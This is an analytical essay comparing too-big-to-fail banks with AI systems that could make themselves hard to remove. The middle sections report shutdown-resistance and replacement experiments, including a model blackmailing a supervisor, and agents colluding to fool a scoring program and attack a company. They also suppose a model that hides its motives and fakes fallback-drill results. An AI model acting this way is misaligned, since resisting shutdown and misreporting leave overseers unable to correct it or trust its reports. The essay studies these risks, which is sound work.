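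Regulators set the surcharge according to how much damage a bank's failure could do, not by measuring the bank's funding advantage. The surcharge's formal purpose is to absorb losses, and it discourages growth mainly as a side effect. The price comparison also leaves out some benefits of extra capital. *Twelve Years after the Financial Crisis*, a set of comments on the Financial Stability Board's draft evaluation, faults the board for judging capital mostly by whether it prevents bankruptcy and discourages risk. Banks with plenty of capital can also take a loss without cutting back lending or selling assets, which makes a crisis less likely to spread.

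Official thresholds can give banks a size to aim for. The Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform law of 2010, originally treated banks with more than $50 billion of assets as systemically important. Brewer and Jagtiani noted that Congress had unintentionally set an official size for too big to fail, at half the level they had inferred from mergers. Share prices in 1984 had already shown that investors will pay for a place on such a list. A government that names the systemically important banks therefore has to charge them more than the label is worth to them.

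A charge on size also does little about protection that banks gain together. None of the ten banks in the example is especially large, so a surcharge on the biggest would miss the problem. A charge of slightly more than $200 million a year on every bank that borrows short-term would solve it, because the risky choice would then lose money even with a rescue. Farhi and Tirole draw the same general lesson and argue for macroprudential supervision, in which regulators watch the risks that banks share as well as the health of each bank.

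All these charges are based on the assumption that whoever benefits from the protection would give it up for money. That is a fair assumption about a bank's shareholders, who value protection because it raises their profits. An AI system that valued its continued operation for reasons other than profit might respond to a charge only through the people who had to pay it.

### Whether the advantage shrank after 2008

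Nobody can observe what a large bank would pay to borrow if lenders expected no rescue, so economists must estimate it. The Financial Stability Board (2021) concluded in its final evaluation that the reforms had made banks more resilient and easier to wind down, and that measures of moral hazard had improved. However, according to the trade outlet Finadium, the evidence suggested that the funding advantage of systemically important banks had fallen since the reforms began in 2012 but was still larger than before the crisis.

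*Did Too-Big-To-Fail Reforms Work Globally?* (2020), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics, reports that the implicit subsidy fell in Europe and the United States but not in Asian countries. Credit rating agencies also considered European and American plans for handling a failed bank more credible. We would expect this pattern if lenders respond to the risk of losing money.

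*The Decline of Too Big to Fail* (Berndt, Duffie and Zhu, 2025) gives the most detailed American estimate. It uses share prices, option prices and accounts to estimate how close six large US banks were to insolvency, then compares that risk with what lenders charged. If a bank looks risky to its shareholders but its lenders charge very little, the lenders probably expect a rescue. For the same risk of insolvency, these banks paid about 170 percent more for large-scale market borrowing after the crisis than before it.

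The underlying probabilities are less dramatic than this suggests. *Still too big to fail?* (2025), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, reports that before the crisis, market prices implied only about a 5 percent chance that the government would let a too-big-to-fail bank's creditors take losses. That chance rose to around 10 percent afterwards and eventually to as much as 20 percent. On average, lenders still seemed to put the chance of a rescue at roughly 87 percent.

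Both findings can be true because what lenders charge a bank for the risk of loss can more than double while they remain confident that the state will pay. Suppose a bank has a 1 percent chance of becoming insolvent this year, and its creditors would then lose 40 percent of their money without a rescue. If they expected no rescue, they would need 40 cents a year for every $100 they lend to cover that risk. If they thought there was only a 5 percent chance that the state would not rescue them, they would need 2 cents. If that chance rose to 13 percent, they would need 5.2 cents, which is 160 percent more.

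The exact probabilities deserve little trust, because they evidently depend a great deal on how the economists build the model. In 2020 Duffie reported from an earlier version of the same research that the chance of a bailout had fallen from 65 percent to about 20 percent. The published figures also show a decline, but they start and finish far higher. The American Action Forum's witness had called measuring the subsidy an elusive quest, because so many other things affect a bank's borrowing costs.

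A newer study, Falasconi's *Bailout Expectations, Default Risk and the Dynamics of Bank Credit Spreads* (2025), uses a different model and also finds that bailout expectations fell. It examines why large American banks paid 34 basis points more on their unsecured debt, relative to safe rates, after 2010 than before 2008, even though option prices implied that the banks had become less likely to default. Falasconi attributes 28 points of the increase to weaker expectations of a bailout and 18 to worse prospects for the banks' assets, partly offset by a reduction of about 12 from tighter capital rules. The paper has not yet appeared in a journal, but its method separates these causes instead of treating every rise in borrowing costs as a loss of faith in rescues.

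The American studies and the global evaluation seem to disagree about whether large banks enjoy more or less protection than before 2008, possibly because they make different comparisons. Berndt and colleagues compare large banks with their own past, whereas the subsidy estimates for the global evaluation compare them with other firms. If lenders once expected rescues for medium-sized banks too and then stopped expecting them entirely, the gap in expected protection between large and medium-sized banks could widen even as lenders came to think rescues of large banks less likely.

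Duffie reports that growth also slowed, with the largest American banks much less eager to expand once their debt subsidy shrank. This is what one would expect if cheaper borrowing had encouraged them to grow. But capital rules tightened in the same years and would also have slowed growth, so he can't attribute the change to bailout expectations alone. He was also cautious about the replacement for bailouts, which converts part of a failing bank's debt into shares. When he wrote, no government had tried it on an extremely large bank.

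## Checking whether an AI system would seek protection

Bank boards that bought rivals to become too big to fail wanted the profits that protection would bring. Writers on AI expect a misaligned system to seek protection for a more general reason. A system can usually achieve more of its goal while it is running, so almost any goal gives it a reason to avoid shutdown, even if it isn't conscious or afraid of death.

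### Why staying on serves most goals

Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, because systems with very different goals would converge on the same means. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines the argument and a formal proof by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. The proof rests on six assumptions about an agent's preferences and choices, but simple expected values can show how it works.

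Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself, values continuing at U and shutting down at P. Its operators will press the off button with probability g, but the agent can reduce that probability to f by interfering.

- If the agent leaves the button alone, it expects (1 − g)U + gP.
- If it interferes, it expects (1 − f)U + fP.
- The gain from interfering is the difference, (g − f)(U − P).

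Since g is larger than f, the gain from interfering is positive whenever the agent values continuing more than shutting down. If U is 100, P is 20 and interfering cuts the chance of a shutdown from 50 to 10 percent, the gain is 0.4 × 80, or 32. The agent will interfere unless the downsides of interfering outweigh that gain, whatever its goal is. By the same formula, an agent that expected to do better switched off would press the shutdown button itself.

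Thornley assumes that the agent cares only about results, not whether it tampered with the button. Developers could try to train an agent to dislike tampering, and in this example a dislike worth more than 32 would stop it.

Thorstad has two further objections. The first is that an agent may have several goals at once, including respect for what people want, and staying on can help one goal while damaging another. The second is that writers use the argument to predict that agents will resist shutdown even when their actions would cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Such a catastrophe would ruin many of the goals that staying on was supposed to serve. The second objection matters less for an entrenched system in insurance, which could do great damage without ruining its own goal. The first matters a good deal, because a system can have an aim that its developers did not intend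 and still have learned to follow instructions, and its behaviour then depends on which is stronger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly argues that continued operation could become useful to a system, depending on its objective and constraints, but that not every capable AI must resist intervention.

### What making itself indispensable would add

By making itself indispensable, an agent can reduce the chance that its operators will try to switch it off, instead of having to act against them by blocking the off button just as they try to use it. The insurers in the earlier example should have switched their model off only if they put the probability of disaster above 8 percent. A strategic system could protect itself by raising the cost of shutdown, which would raise that threshold, or by lowering the insurers' estimate of the danger.

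Suppose the insurers ask the model which job it should take on next, writing letters to customers or running the nightly payments. Both would save the same amount of money, but customers can wait for a letter more easily than for a payment. A system trying only to be useful would have no reason to prefer the payments, but a strategic one would prefer them because they would make it harder to remove. It would have to hide that reason, since the insurers would think it more dangerous if they knew. It would also have to adapt to countermeasures. For instance, if the insurers began practising how to work without the model, it might tell them that the drills wasted staff time.

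Some bank boards probably bought rivals partly to become too big to fail, so seeking protection strategically doesn't by itself distinguish an AI system from a bank. The AI system would differ in seeking protection to serve an aim that money might not satisfy, and in doing so through its ordinary work for the people who might want to remove it.

It is hard to tell whether an AI system is deliberately making others depend on it. A model that takes on payments and runs them well may be trying to entrench itself, or it may just be good at payments. Useful evidence would have to come from cases where the most helpful choice differs from the one that would most entrench the model.

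### Tests of shutdown and replacement

The non-profit Palisade Research first reported the best-known shutdown experiment in 2025. In the version that Thorstad describes, thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems. Partway through, the researchers told each model that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time.

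Thorstad does not find this surprising, because the models were told to finish the problems and had no reason to think that a shutdown would do more than interrupt them. When the researchers told the models to comply with a shutdown, resistance fell to 0 percent in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. Resistance in Grok 4 fell to 2 percent when it was told to put shutdown above everything else.

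Researchers at Google DeepMind then gave three leading models clearer instructions on how to let the shutdown happen, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that the shutdown would wipe them and make way for a more capable system. If the models had a general drive to survive, that news should have increased their resistance. However, *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that the models in Palisade's tests resisted more when told they would never run again. The models' behaviour evidently depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. The simplest explanation for most of the resistance is that the models were trying to finish the task.

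A much larger test followed in October 2026. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), including Thornley, inserted shutdown requests into recordings of AI agents at work and asked a model to respond. They tested seven models on 150 recordings, using six wordings of the request at ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 trials. The recordings came from two programming benchmarks and from real conversations between software developers and AI tools. Each model could check whether the request came from its operator by verifying a digital signature.

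The models failed to comply in 3.6 percent of trials on Terminal-Bench 2, 0.8 percent on the other benchmark and 1.4 percent in the real conversations. The table gives the Terminal-Bench 2 results. The researchers also ran trials without a signature check, and in some of these they hid fake shutdown requests in files that the model read while working.

| Model | Ignored a real request, signature check available | Ignored a real request, no signature check | Stopped for a fake request |
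|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of real requests to stop when it could not verify them and none when it could, so some apparent resistance is probably caution about who is asking. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually obeyed real requests, but it also stopped for most of the fake ones, so an outsider could easily have interrupted its work.

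Some models confirmed the signature and carried on anyway, so caution can't explain every case. Kimi K3 verified one request and then postponed the shutdown, saying its work was "complete and unsubmitted". Other models wrote that the task came first, and many continued without giving a reason. Biyani and colleagues warn that these explanations do not establish a model's motivation. Still, most of the stated reasons concern the task or doubts about the request. Each trial also ends soon after a single request, so the method could not detect a plan that took months.

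Replacement is a more direct test of self-preservation, because the work can continue without the model. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes Claude, published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of sixteen models from several developers. In its best-known scenario, Claude read fictional company emails from which it could infer that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Most of the models resorted to blackmail, corporate spying or something similar in at least some scenarios. Instructions not to do so reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it.

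Anthropic also tried a version in which the replacement had the same goals as the existing model, and most models still resorted to blackmail. This is the strongest sign in these experiments of a motive beyond finishing a task, although Anthropic's researchers suspected a mixture of self-preservation, poor reasoning and distrust of the setup. The scenarios were also artificial, and *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* points out that the researchers had deliberately removed less harmful options. The results show what models can do when they have few alternatives, but provide little evidence of how often models would do it in an ordinary office.

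*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. It rates the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that supporting evidence exists but has serious flaws. The rating does not measure how likely the danger is. The evidence came from narrow experiments, a small number of studies, or both. None of the 19 studies earned a high rating for how well its results would carry over to real use, which is the only setting where a system could make itself indispensable.

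A newer experiment comes closer to the insurers' problem. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers asked models whether a company should replace an AI system with one that scored better. Each model considered the same case twice, first in the role of the system already in use and then as the proposed replacement. According to *Existential Indifference* (2026), a paper on how models write about their own ending, the test counts a model as biased if it invents switching costs to keep its place and dismisses the same costs when it is the candidate. Such a model could mislead an insurer that asked whether to replace it, but exaggerating how much people depend on it would not make them dependent.

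None of these experiments shows a model deliberately making people depend on it. A direct test would offer a model several equally useful jobs, some of which would make it harder to remove, and check whether its choices changed once it learned that it was going to be replaced. Until someone runs such a test, evidence that models sometimes resist a shutdown in progress only indirectly supports the claim that they would prepare for one years ahead.

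### One agent or many

The first proposed difference describes a misaligned AI system as a single actor, but a provider may run thousands of copies of a model at once, each with its own task and record of what it has done. Whether those copies would work together became a practical question in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating.

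METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 percent of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, so they looked for ways to fool the program that would score them. They joined the attack mainly because they hoped to learn how that program worked.

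The agents divided up the work and passed on what they had learned as their runs ended. One of them issued about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Others recruited agents near the end of their runs for experiments that would probably make the recruits fail their own tasks. One agent facing that choice reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

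This is almost the opposite of self-preservation in a single copy. However, a copy that ends its run to help the others may still be promoting an aim they share, so testing one copy at a time could miss a group protecting itself. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) mentions other recent research into models that act to preserve another model.

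The agents were still far from acting as a unified group. One recognised the attack as malicious and declined to take part. Others overwrote each other's work or ignored requests to wait, and some began signing their messages after cases of mistaken identity. They also spent days trying to get around a check that OpenAI was not running. METR found no sign of a shared plan to survive or to make OpenAI depend on them. Of 100 sampled agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scoring program and 21 in helping other agents.

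The evidence has important limits. METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, and warns that the model made mistakes and may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the published report, though METR says the missing material was not important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. The investigators did not examine how training produced the behaviour, but one researcher told them that developers had trained the agents to collaborate in some circumstances, which might explain much of it.

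The most common mistake is to assume one agent where there are many models and copies. An economy might depend on AI from six providers, with dozens of versions doing unrelated work. Even if that dependence were very deep, it would not follow that anything had planned it. The opposite mistake is to treat copies as separate companies. Suppose insurers use one copy of a model to process claims and another to audit the first. If the copies have the same flaw, or tend to help each other, the audit provides little assurance. METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose records it was reading. So anyone who talks about what "the AI" would do should establish whether the copies have the same weights, whether they can communicate, and whether there is evidence of a common aim.

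### Dependence that nobody planned

An AI system could become entrenched even if no copy ever tried to protect itself. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) makes the broadest case for this, arguing that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and create. As AI systems take over these roles, institutions need people less, and people lose some of their power to correct those institutions. Each company or government department has a reason to hand work over to AI, since rivals that do so may get ahead.

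Dependence alone doesn't prove that people have lost control. Sienicki and Sienicki, whose argument is theoretical, point out that people may keep the right to decide, other ways of doing the work, and institutions able to change the arrangement. The danger comes when these wear away too.

The insurers could lose their alternatives in much the same way as the ten banks that all borrowed short-term. Suppose ten insurers use the same AI model, and keeping trained claims staff in reserve would cost each of them $30 million a year. If only one insurer relied entirely on the model, a regulator could order it to stop, and its customers could go elsewhere. That insurer would have a good reason to pay for reserve staff. If all ten relied on the model, the regulator would be much less likely to act, because nobody could process the country's claims without it. An insurer that kept its staff would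 then spend $30 million a year more than its rivals to prepare for an order that would probably never come. All ten would end up dependent on the model, even though neither they nor the model had planned it.

The case of GPT-4o suggests that emotional attachment can also protect a model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users objected, some because they missed the older model's warmth, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. Sourbut had warned in *Can't we just unplug it?* of large risks in letting people come to see AI systems as pets, friends or partners.

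No evidence suggests that GPT-4o planned for its users to defend it. Its manner came from training, and OpenAI had already withdrawn one update to the model in April 2025 because the updated version flattered people too much. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to users' short-term reactions. A company that trains a model to please users can produce one that users will fight to keep, just as lenders encouraged big banks to grow by charging them less.

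The protection was also limited. Attachment delayed GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT, but OpenAI retired it in 2026 despite renewed objections. OpenAI had newer models to offer, and few businesses would have stopped working without GPT-4o. Withdrawing a model that people both loved and needed for their work would be a harder test.

An AI system could gain protection without seeking it, through scattered incentives closely resembling those in banking. Providers want customers, customers want cheaper or more pleasant service, and each extra user makes officials more reluctant to switch the system off. The claim that an AI system, unlike banks, would seek protection strategically therefore compares the usual history of banks with only one possible future for AI.

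### What a charge can and cannot change

If dependence grows because it is profitable, a government can reduce that profit. The G-SIB surcharge does this for large banks, and regulators don't have to prove that any of them sought protection. A government could impose a similar charge on the provider of the insurers' model. The fallback in the earlier example cost $3 billion. If the charge were $4 billion whenever customers had no working fallback, the provider's shareholders would save $1 billion by paying for one.

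A misaligned model has no shareholders, and losing money would matter to it only if money served its aim. A charge or a fine changes the provider's incentives, and it affects the model only if the provider then retrains, restricts or withdraws it. The provider can't correct an aim it doesn't know about, so even a heavy fine for harm would at most encourage it to look harder for such aims.

Charges and fines address dependence that develops unplanned, but they can't be relied on to stop a system that is building dependence on purpose. Such a system might even help the provider avoid the charge. If the provider asked it to design the fallback drills and report the results, it could make the fallback look ready when it was not. A fallback that people built and tested without the model's help would still make the model easier to remove.

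Training could arguably do for a model what incentives do for a bank. Developers reward and penalise behaviour during training, so they could penalise a model for resisting shutdown or for making itself hard to replace. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) provides some evidence that training affects such behaviour. It describes a model given extra training on example answers that treated its continued operation as worth preserving. In one test, the model played a university help-desk assistant during an account migration. A separate AI judge gave it 8 out of 10 for self-preservation because it argued clearly for its own continuation, though it did not refuse or deceive anyone. Some of the example answers cited working relationships and knowledge that a replacement would lose. A system might use such arguments to persuade people that they could not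 do without it.

If training can add this behaviour, it may also be able to remove it. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering* looks for a way to make a very small model more accepting of shutdown by adjusting its internal activity. But training can also have unintended effects. The same study cites Perez and colleagues (2023), who found that models expressed a greater wish to avoid shutdown after more training on human ratings. Rewarding an agent for finishing long tasks may likewise teach it to treat interruptions as obstacles.

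Training also has to achieve something different from a bank surcharge. The surcharge makes some profitable choices less attractive but leaves shareholders as keen on profit as before. Training has to change the model's aims, or at least make it obey people when its aims conflict with theirs. If this succeeds, the model no longer needs an outside charge to discourage it from seeking protection. But a strategic model that recognised a test could behave well until the test was over. A supervisor can check a bank's accounts to see whether it has raised the extra capital, while a developer who sees a model accept shutdown in every test still can't be sure whether training removed the aim of seeking protection or taught the model to hide it.

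## Checking whether other institutions can take over a bank's work

The second proposed difference starts from the claim that when a bank stops operating, others can take over its work. This is only partly true, because rivals can take over some of a large bank's jobs in a weekend but need months or years for others. Regulators use the term "substitutability" for how readily others can take over the work of an institution or system that stops.

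Besides taking deposits, handling payments and making loans, large banks hold securities in custody, which means keeping shares and bonds for their owners, collecting the interest and dividends, and delivering the securities when an owner sells. Some are also market-makers, which means they quote prices at which they will buy or sell a security at any time, so an investor who wants to sell doesn't have to wait for a buyer.

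The table gives rough speeds for replacing a bank in each job, assuming that its rivals are healthy.

| Function | Who could take it over | How fast | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | Almost any other bank | A weekend | A very large bank may find no buyer |
| Payments | The bank that takes the deposits | A weekend for ordinary accounts, much longer for a bank that other banks pay through | Other firms' systems connect directly to the failed bank's |
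| Lending | Any buyer for existing loans, but only a bank that gets to know the borrower for new ones | A weekend for existing loans, months or years for new credit to small firms | The new lender doesn't know which borrowers are reliable |
| Custody | A handful of very large custodians | Months or longer | The volume of securities, and the systems built around one custodian |
| Market-making | Other dealers in the same securities | Minutes to days in a calm market | In a crisis the other dealers cut back as well |

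Rivals are not always healthy. In the "too many to fail" problem, even deposits become hard to hand over.

### Selling a bank over a weekend

On Friday 30 January 2026, the Illinois banking regulator closed Metropolitan Capital Bank & Trust, a Chicago bank with one office, and appointed the FDIC as receiver, giving it legal control of the failed bank. The FDIC (2026) announced the same day that First Independence Bank would take over substantially all the deposits. The office was to reopen as a First Independence branch on Monday 2 February, and customers did not need to do anything.

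Metropolitan had $261.1 million of assets. First Independence of Detroit took $251 million of them along with all $212.1 million of deposits, and the FDIC kept the remaining assets to sell later (American Banker, 2026). The FDIC expected the failure to cost its insurance fund $19.7 million (RegReport, *$261 million Chicago bank becomes first to fail in 2026*, 2026), or about 7.5 percent of Metropolitan's assets.

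The bank could change hands this quickly partly because a deposit is a standard product. A dollar in an account at First Independence buys the same things as a dollar in an account at Metropolitan, so customers lost little. The buyer also already had a banking licence, staff who knew the rules, and connections to the same payment networks. A technology company with more money and better software could not have taken over that weekend, because it would have needed permission to take deposits.

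The sale also depended on good records. A bank's ledger lists how much the bank owes each customer and how much each borrower owes the bank, so a buyer can see what it is taking on. When a bank is closed, FDIC staff check each balance in the ledger against the original documents and assign it either to the buyer or to the FDIC as receiver (FDIC, 2026).

The method also works for larger banks. On Friday 27 November 2026 regulators closed United Fidelity, an Indiana bank with about $5.9 billion of assets, more than twenty times Metropolitan's. First Citizens, a North Carolina bank, had won it in a competitive auction. CBS News' *Former United Fidelity Bank branches reopen as First Citizens banks after failure* reports that some branches reopened under First Citizens' name on Saturday and the others on Monday.

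First Citizens kept United Fidelity's operations in place that weekend. It hired all the staff and will keep the branches for at least 90 days, according to WSOC TV's *What NC bank gains in its latest acquisition* (2026). dpa-AFX's *First Citizens Bank Acquires United Fidelity Bank Assets From FDIC* (2026) reports that it also put off moving the accounts to its own computer systems. So on Monday morning, much the same staff were serving United Fidelity's customers with the same software.

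Someone also had to pay for the bad loans. According to Business Today's *Biggest collapse since 2024* (2026), First Citizens bought the assets at a discount of about $2.6 billion and left behind some brokered deposits, which intermediaries place with banks on behalf of savers. It took on about $4.5 billion of United Fidelity's $5.4 billion in deposits. The FDIC put the cost to its insurance fund at $1.83 billion, 10News' *United Fidelity Bank seized in biggest US bank failure since 2024* reports. Without that money, a healthy bank would have had little reason to take over a failing one at such short notice.

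Some buyers want less than First Citizens took. When Georgia's regulator closed Community Bank and Trust – West Georgia in May 2026, the buyer took substantially all the insured deposits but only certain assets, according to FDIC's *Anchor Bank Assumes Insured Deposits of Community Bank and Trust* (2026). In such a sale, a customer with more than the insured $250,000 has to wait for the receiver to repay whatever it can of the rest.

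A failed bank can also be too large for another bank to take over. Continental Illinois, for example, found no buyer in 1984. A bank that can absorb a very large one is usually very large already, and the purchase makes it larger. Replacing a failed bank this way can therefore make its buyer harder to replace, as may have happened when First Citizens bought most of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023.

### What borrowers lose with their bank

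When a bank is sold, its existing loans move to the buyer. Borrowers owe the same amount on the same terms and now pay the buyer. But a borrower who will need another loan next year cannot count on the buyer to provide it, because the old bank's willingness to lend again was never part of any contract.

A boatyard might sell most of its boats in spring and run short of money every winter. Its banker has seen it repay every June for fifteen years, and renews the loan each November after a short conversation. The bank's ledger records the repayments, but not what the banker has learned about the owner. A new lender sees falling cash and unsold boats, and may refuse the loan, ask for more security, or take months to study the business.

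In *Nonmonetary Effects of the Financial Crisis in the Propagation of the Great Depression* (1983), Ben Bernanke argued that bank failures in the early 1930s shrank the money supply and also made it more expensive to tell good borrowers from bad ones, because the banks employing the people who knew the difference had closed. By the end of 1933, failures and mergers had left the United States with just over half the banks it had in 1929.

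Bernanke tested the idea with monthly figures from between the world wars. He first tried to predict industrial output from unexpected changes in the money supply. Those predictions captured no more than half of the fall in output between mid-1930 and March 1933. When he added the deposits of failing banks and the debts of failing businesses, the predictions came much closer to actual output.

This evidence is suggestive, but the direction of cause is hard to establish. Recessions bankrupt borrowers, and their defaults bring down banks, so bank failures and falling output would go together even if lending relationships did not matter. A better test would use banks that closed for reasons unrelated to their borrowers' finances.

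Adam Ashcraft's *Are Banks Really Special?* (2005) examines two Texas banking groups, First RepublicBank, which failed in 1988, and First City, which failed in 1992. Each group owned dozens of local banks. Some of these banks were healthy, but the FDIC closed them because of their financial ties to insolvent banks in the same group. Ashcraft compared income changes in the affected counties with those elsewhere and found that closing a healthy bank reduced real income in its county by about 3 percent, apparently permanently.

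Other banks took over the deposits in these cases, so customers kept their accounts. The damage seems to have come through lending, which fell after the closures. The result comes from one state during a bad period for its oil and property businesses, and Ashcraft could not choose which counties had banks from the two groups. It is still the finding that is hardest to reconcile with the view that a successful sale leaves the local economy unchanged.

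Texas in 1988 may be a poor guide to modern finance, since firms can now borrow from banks across the country. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich examined much larger loans in *The Employment Effects of Credit Market Disruptions* (2014). He matched the borrowing records of about 2,000 American firms to their employment figures to test whether firms whose usual lenders got into trouble in 2008 did worse than those whose lenders stayed healthy. He judged a lender's health mainly by how much it had cut loans to its other customers, so that a firm's own difficulties wouldn't affect the measure.

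After Lehman Brothers failed, clients of weaker lenders were less likely to get a new loan than clients of healthier ones, paid more when they did get one, and cut more jobs. The health of a firm's old lender should hardly have mattered if firms could easily switch. Chodorow-Reich estimates that the withdrawal of credit explains between a third and a half of the fall in employment at the small and medium-sized firms in his sample over the following year. For the largest firms, and those that publish the most information about themselves, he could not rule out that it had no effect.

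That pattern fits the boatyard example. A large company with published accounts and traded bonds can show a new lender that it is creditworthy, while a small firm depends more on a lender that already knows it. But the 2008 estimate probably also reflects a shortage of healthy lenders, since so many banks were in trouble at once. A single failure when other banks are healthy should do less harm, though the closures Ashcraft studied suggest it can still do some.

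### The Bank of New York's computer failure

Custody can go wrong much faster than lending, as it did at the Bank of New York, a solvent bank that cleared trades in government securities. The bank received securities from sellers, paid for them, and delivered them to buyers, who then paid the bank. On Thursday 21 November 1985, a software failure left it unable to deliver the securities it had received (Ennis and Price 2015, *Discount Window Lending*). Sellers kept sending securities, and each delivery from them took more money out of the bank's account at the Federal Reserve, while no money came in from buyers.

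The bank borrowed a record $22.6 billion from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to cover the gap. The Los Angeles Times' *Volcker Tells of $30-Billion Bank ‘Glitch’* put the temporary shortfall at $30 billion. The bank could offer good collateral because the fault had left it holding about $23 billion of Treasury securities that should have gone to others. The next morning the New York Fed halted all the bank's securities transactions for about an hour and a half so that the bank could catch up, according to RealClearMarkets' *There's Much More Going On Than You've Been Led to Believe* (2021), an opinion column that draws on later testimony by the New York Fed's president.

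A rival probably could not have taken over in those hours, because the securities were in the Bank of New York's account and the instructions for delivering them were in the software that had failed. A weekend sale works because the buyer can read the ledger and few payments fall due on a Sunday. Here, a buyer could not have read the ledger, and many payments were due. The Federal Reserve lent enough money for everyone else to wait until the bank could do the work again, but it did not take over the work itself.

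The episode shows that a bank can be irreplaceable for a day even though it has competitors. Markets suffered little damage, so it does not show how much harm a longer stoppage would have done. Ennis and Price also point to moral hazard: a bank that expects an emergency loan whenever its computers fail may spend too little on preventing failures.

This business has since become less competitive. In 2016 JPMorgan Chase announced that it would stop settling government securities for dealers, which left BNY Mellon, the Bank of New York's successor, as the only bank providing this service on a large scale. Although both banks were healthy and everyone had notice, the dealers needed more than a year to move.

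### How regulators score substitutability

Regulators try to account for this kind of dependence when they rank the world's largest banks. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors that sets international standards, gives each bank a score, and those above a cut-off become global systemically important banks (G-SIBs). The 2026 list has 29 banks, with JPMorgan at the top (Gandel, 2026, *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises*).

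The score has five categories:

- size
- activity across borders
- interconnectedness, which covers dealings with other financial firms
- complexity
- substitutability

The substitutability category uses figures for custody, payments, underwriting (helping companies and governments to issue shares and bonds) and trading volume. For each figure, the committee divides the bank's amount by the total for a worldwide sample of large banks and multiplies by 10,000:

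**Indicator score = (bank's amount ÷ sample total) × 10,000**

A bank with 3 percent of the total scores 300 basis points. BNY Mellon reported $52.1 trillion of assets under custody or administration at the end of 2024, or about €50.1 trillion at that day's exchange rate. The sample total for custody was €227.9 trillion, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*.

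1. BNY Mellon's share is 50.1 ÷ 227.9, or about 22 percent, so it scores about 2,200 for custody.
2. Custody makes up a third of the substitutability category, so it adds about 730 to the category score before the bank's payments, underwriting and trading count for anything.
3. The committee caps the category at 500.
4. The overall score is the average of the five categories, so substitutability adds 500 ÷ 5, or 100 points. Without the cap, custody alone would have added about 147.

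The calculation somewhat overstates BNY Mellon's custody score, because the company's published total includes assets that it administers but does not hold. The effect of the cap doesn't depend on the exact figure. A bank needs 130 points to count as a G-SIB, and the substitutability score is capped at 100. On the formula alone, a bank that handled every payment and held every security in the sample would not qualify if it scored nothing in the other four categories. Supervisors could still use their judgement to add it to the list.

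The Bank for International Settlements explains that the committee introduced the cap because the category was having a larger effect than intended on banks that dominate payments, underwriting and custody. That is an odd reason to limit a measure of how hard banks are to replace, since those are the banks it should identify. A better argument for some limit is that the score sets the bank's capital surcharge, and more capital would not have repaired the Bank of New York's software.

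The cap matters to the largest banks as well as to the custodians. *Substitutability cap spares JPM, Citi higher Basel G-Sib surcharges*, an analysis by the trade publication Risk.net, found that JPMorgan and Citigroup would have faced higher capital requirements without it. Portfolio's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026) shows BNY Mellon and State Street, another big custodian, in the lowest group on the 2026 list. Their extra capital requirement is 1 percent, compared with 2.5 percent for JPMorgan.

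According to Mondaq (2018), the committee hoped in 2018 to find a better measure of substitutability at its next review, due by 2021, so that it could remove the cap. It did not open a new consultation on the scoring method until October 2026 (Bank for International Settlements, *Basel Committee finalises measures to address window-dressing in the G-SIB framework*, 2026). On the same day, it published final rules against window dressing, in which banks briefly shrink before a reporting date to lower their scores.

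A better formula would still have to make up for the limits of market share, which measures how much work other institutions would have to take on, but not whether they have the staff, records and spare capacity to do it, or how long customers can wait. A bank with a fifth of a market may have ten rivals that could absorb its customers within days, while a bank with a twentieth of all payments may be the only one that can settle a particular kind of trade.

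### Judging the whole bank by its easiest job

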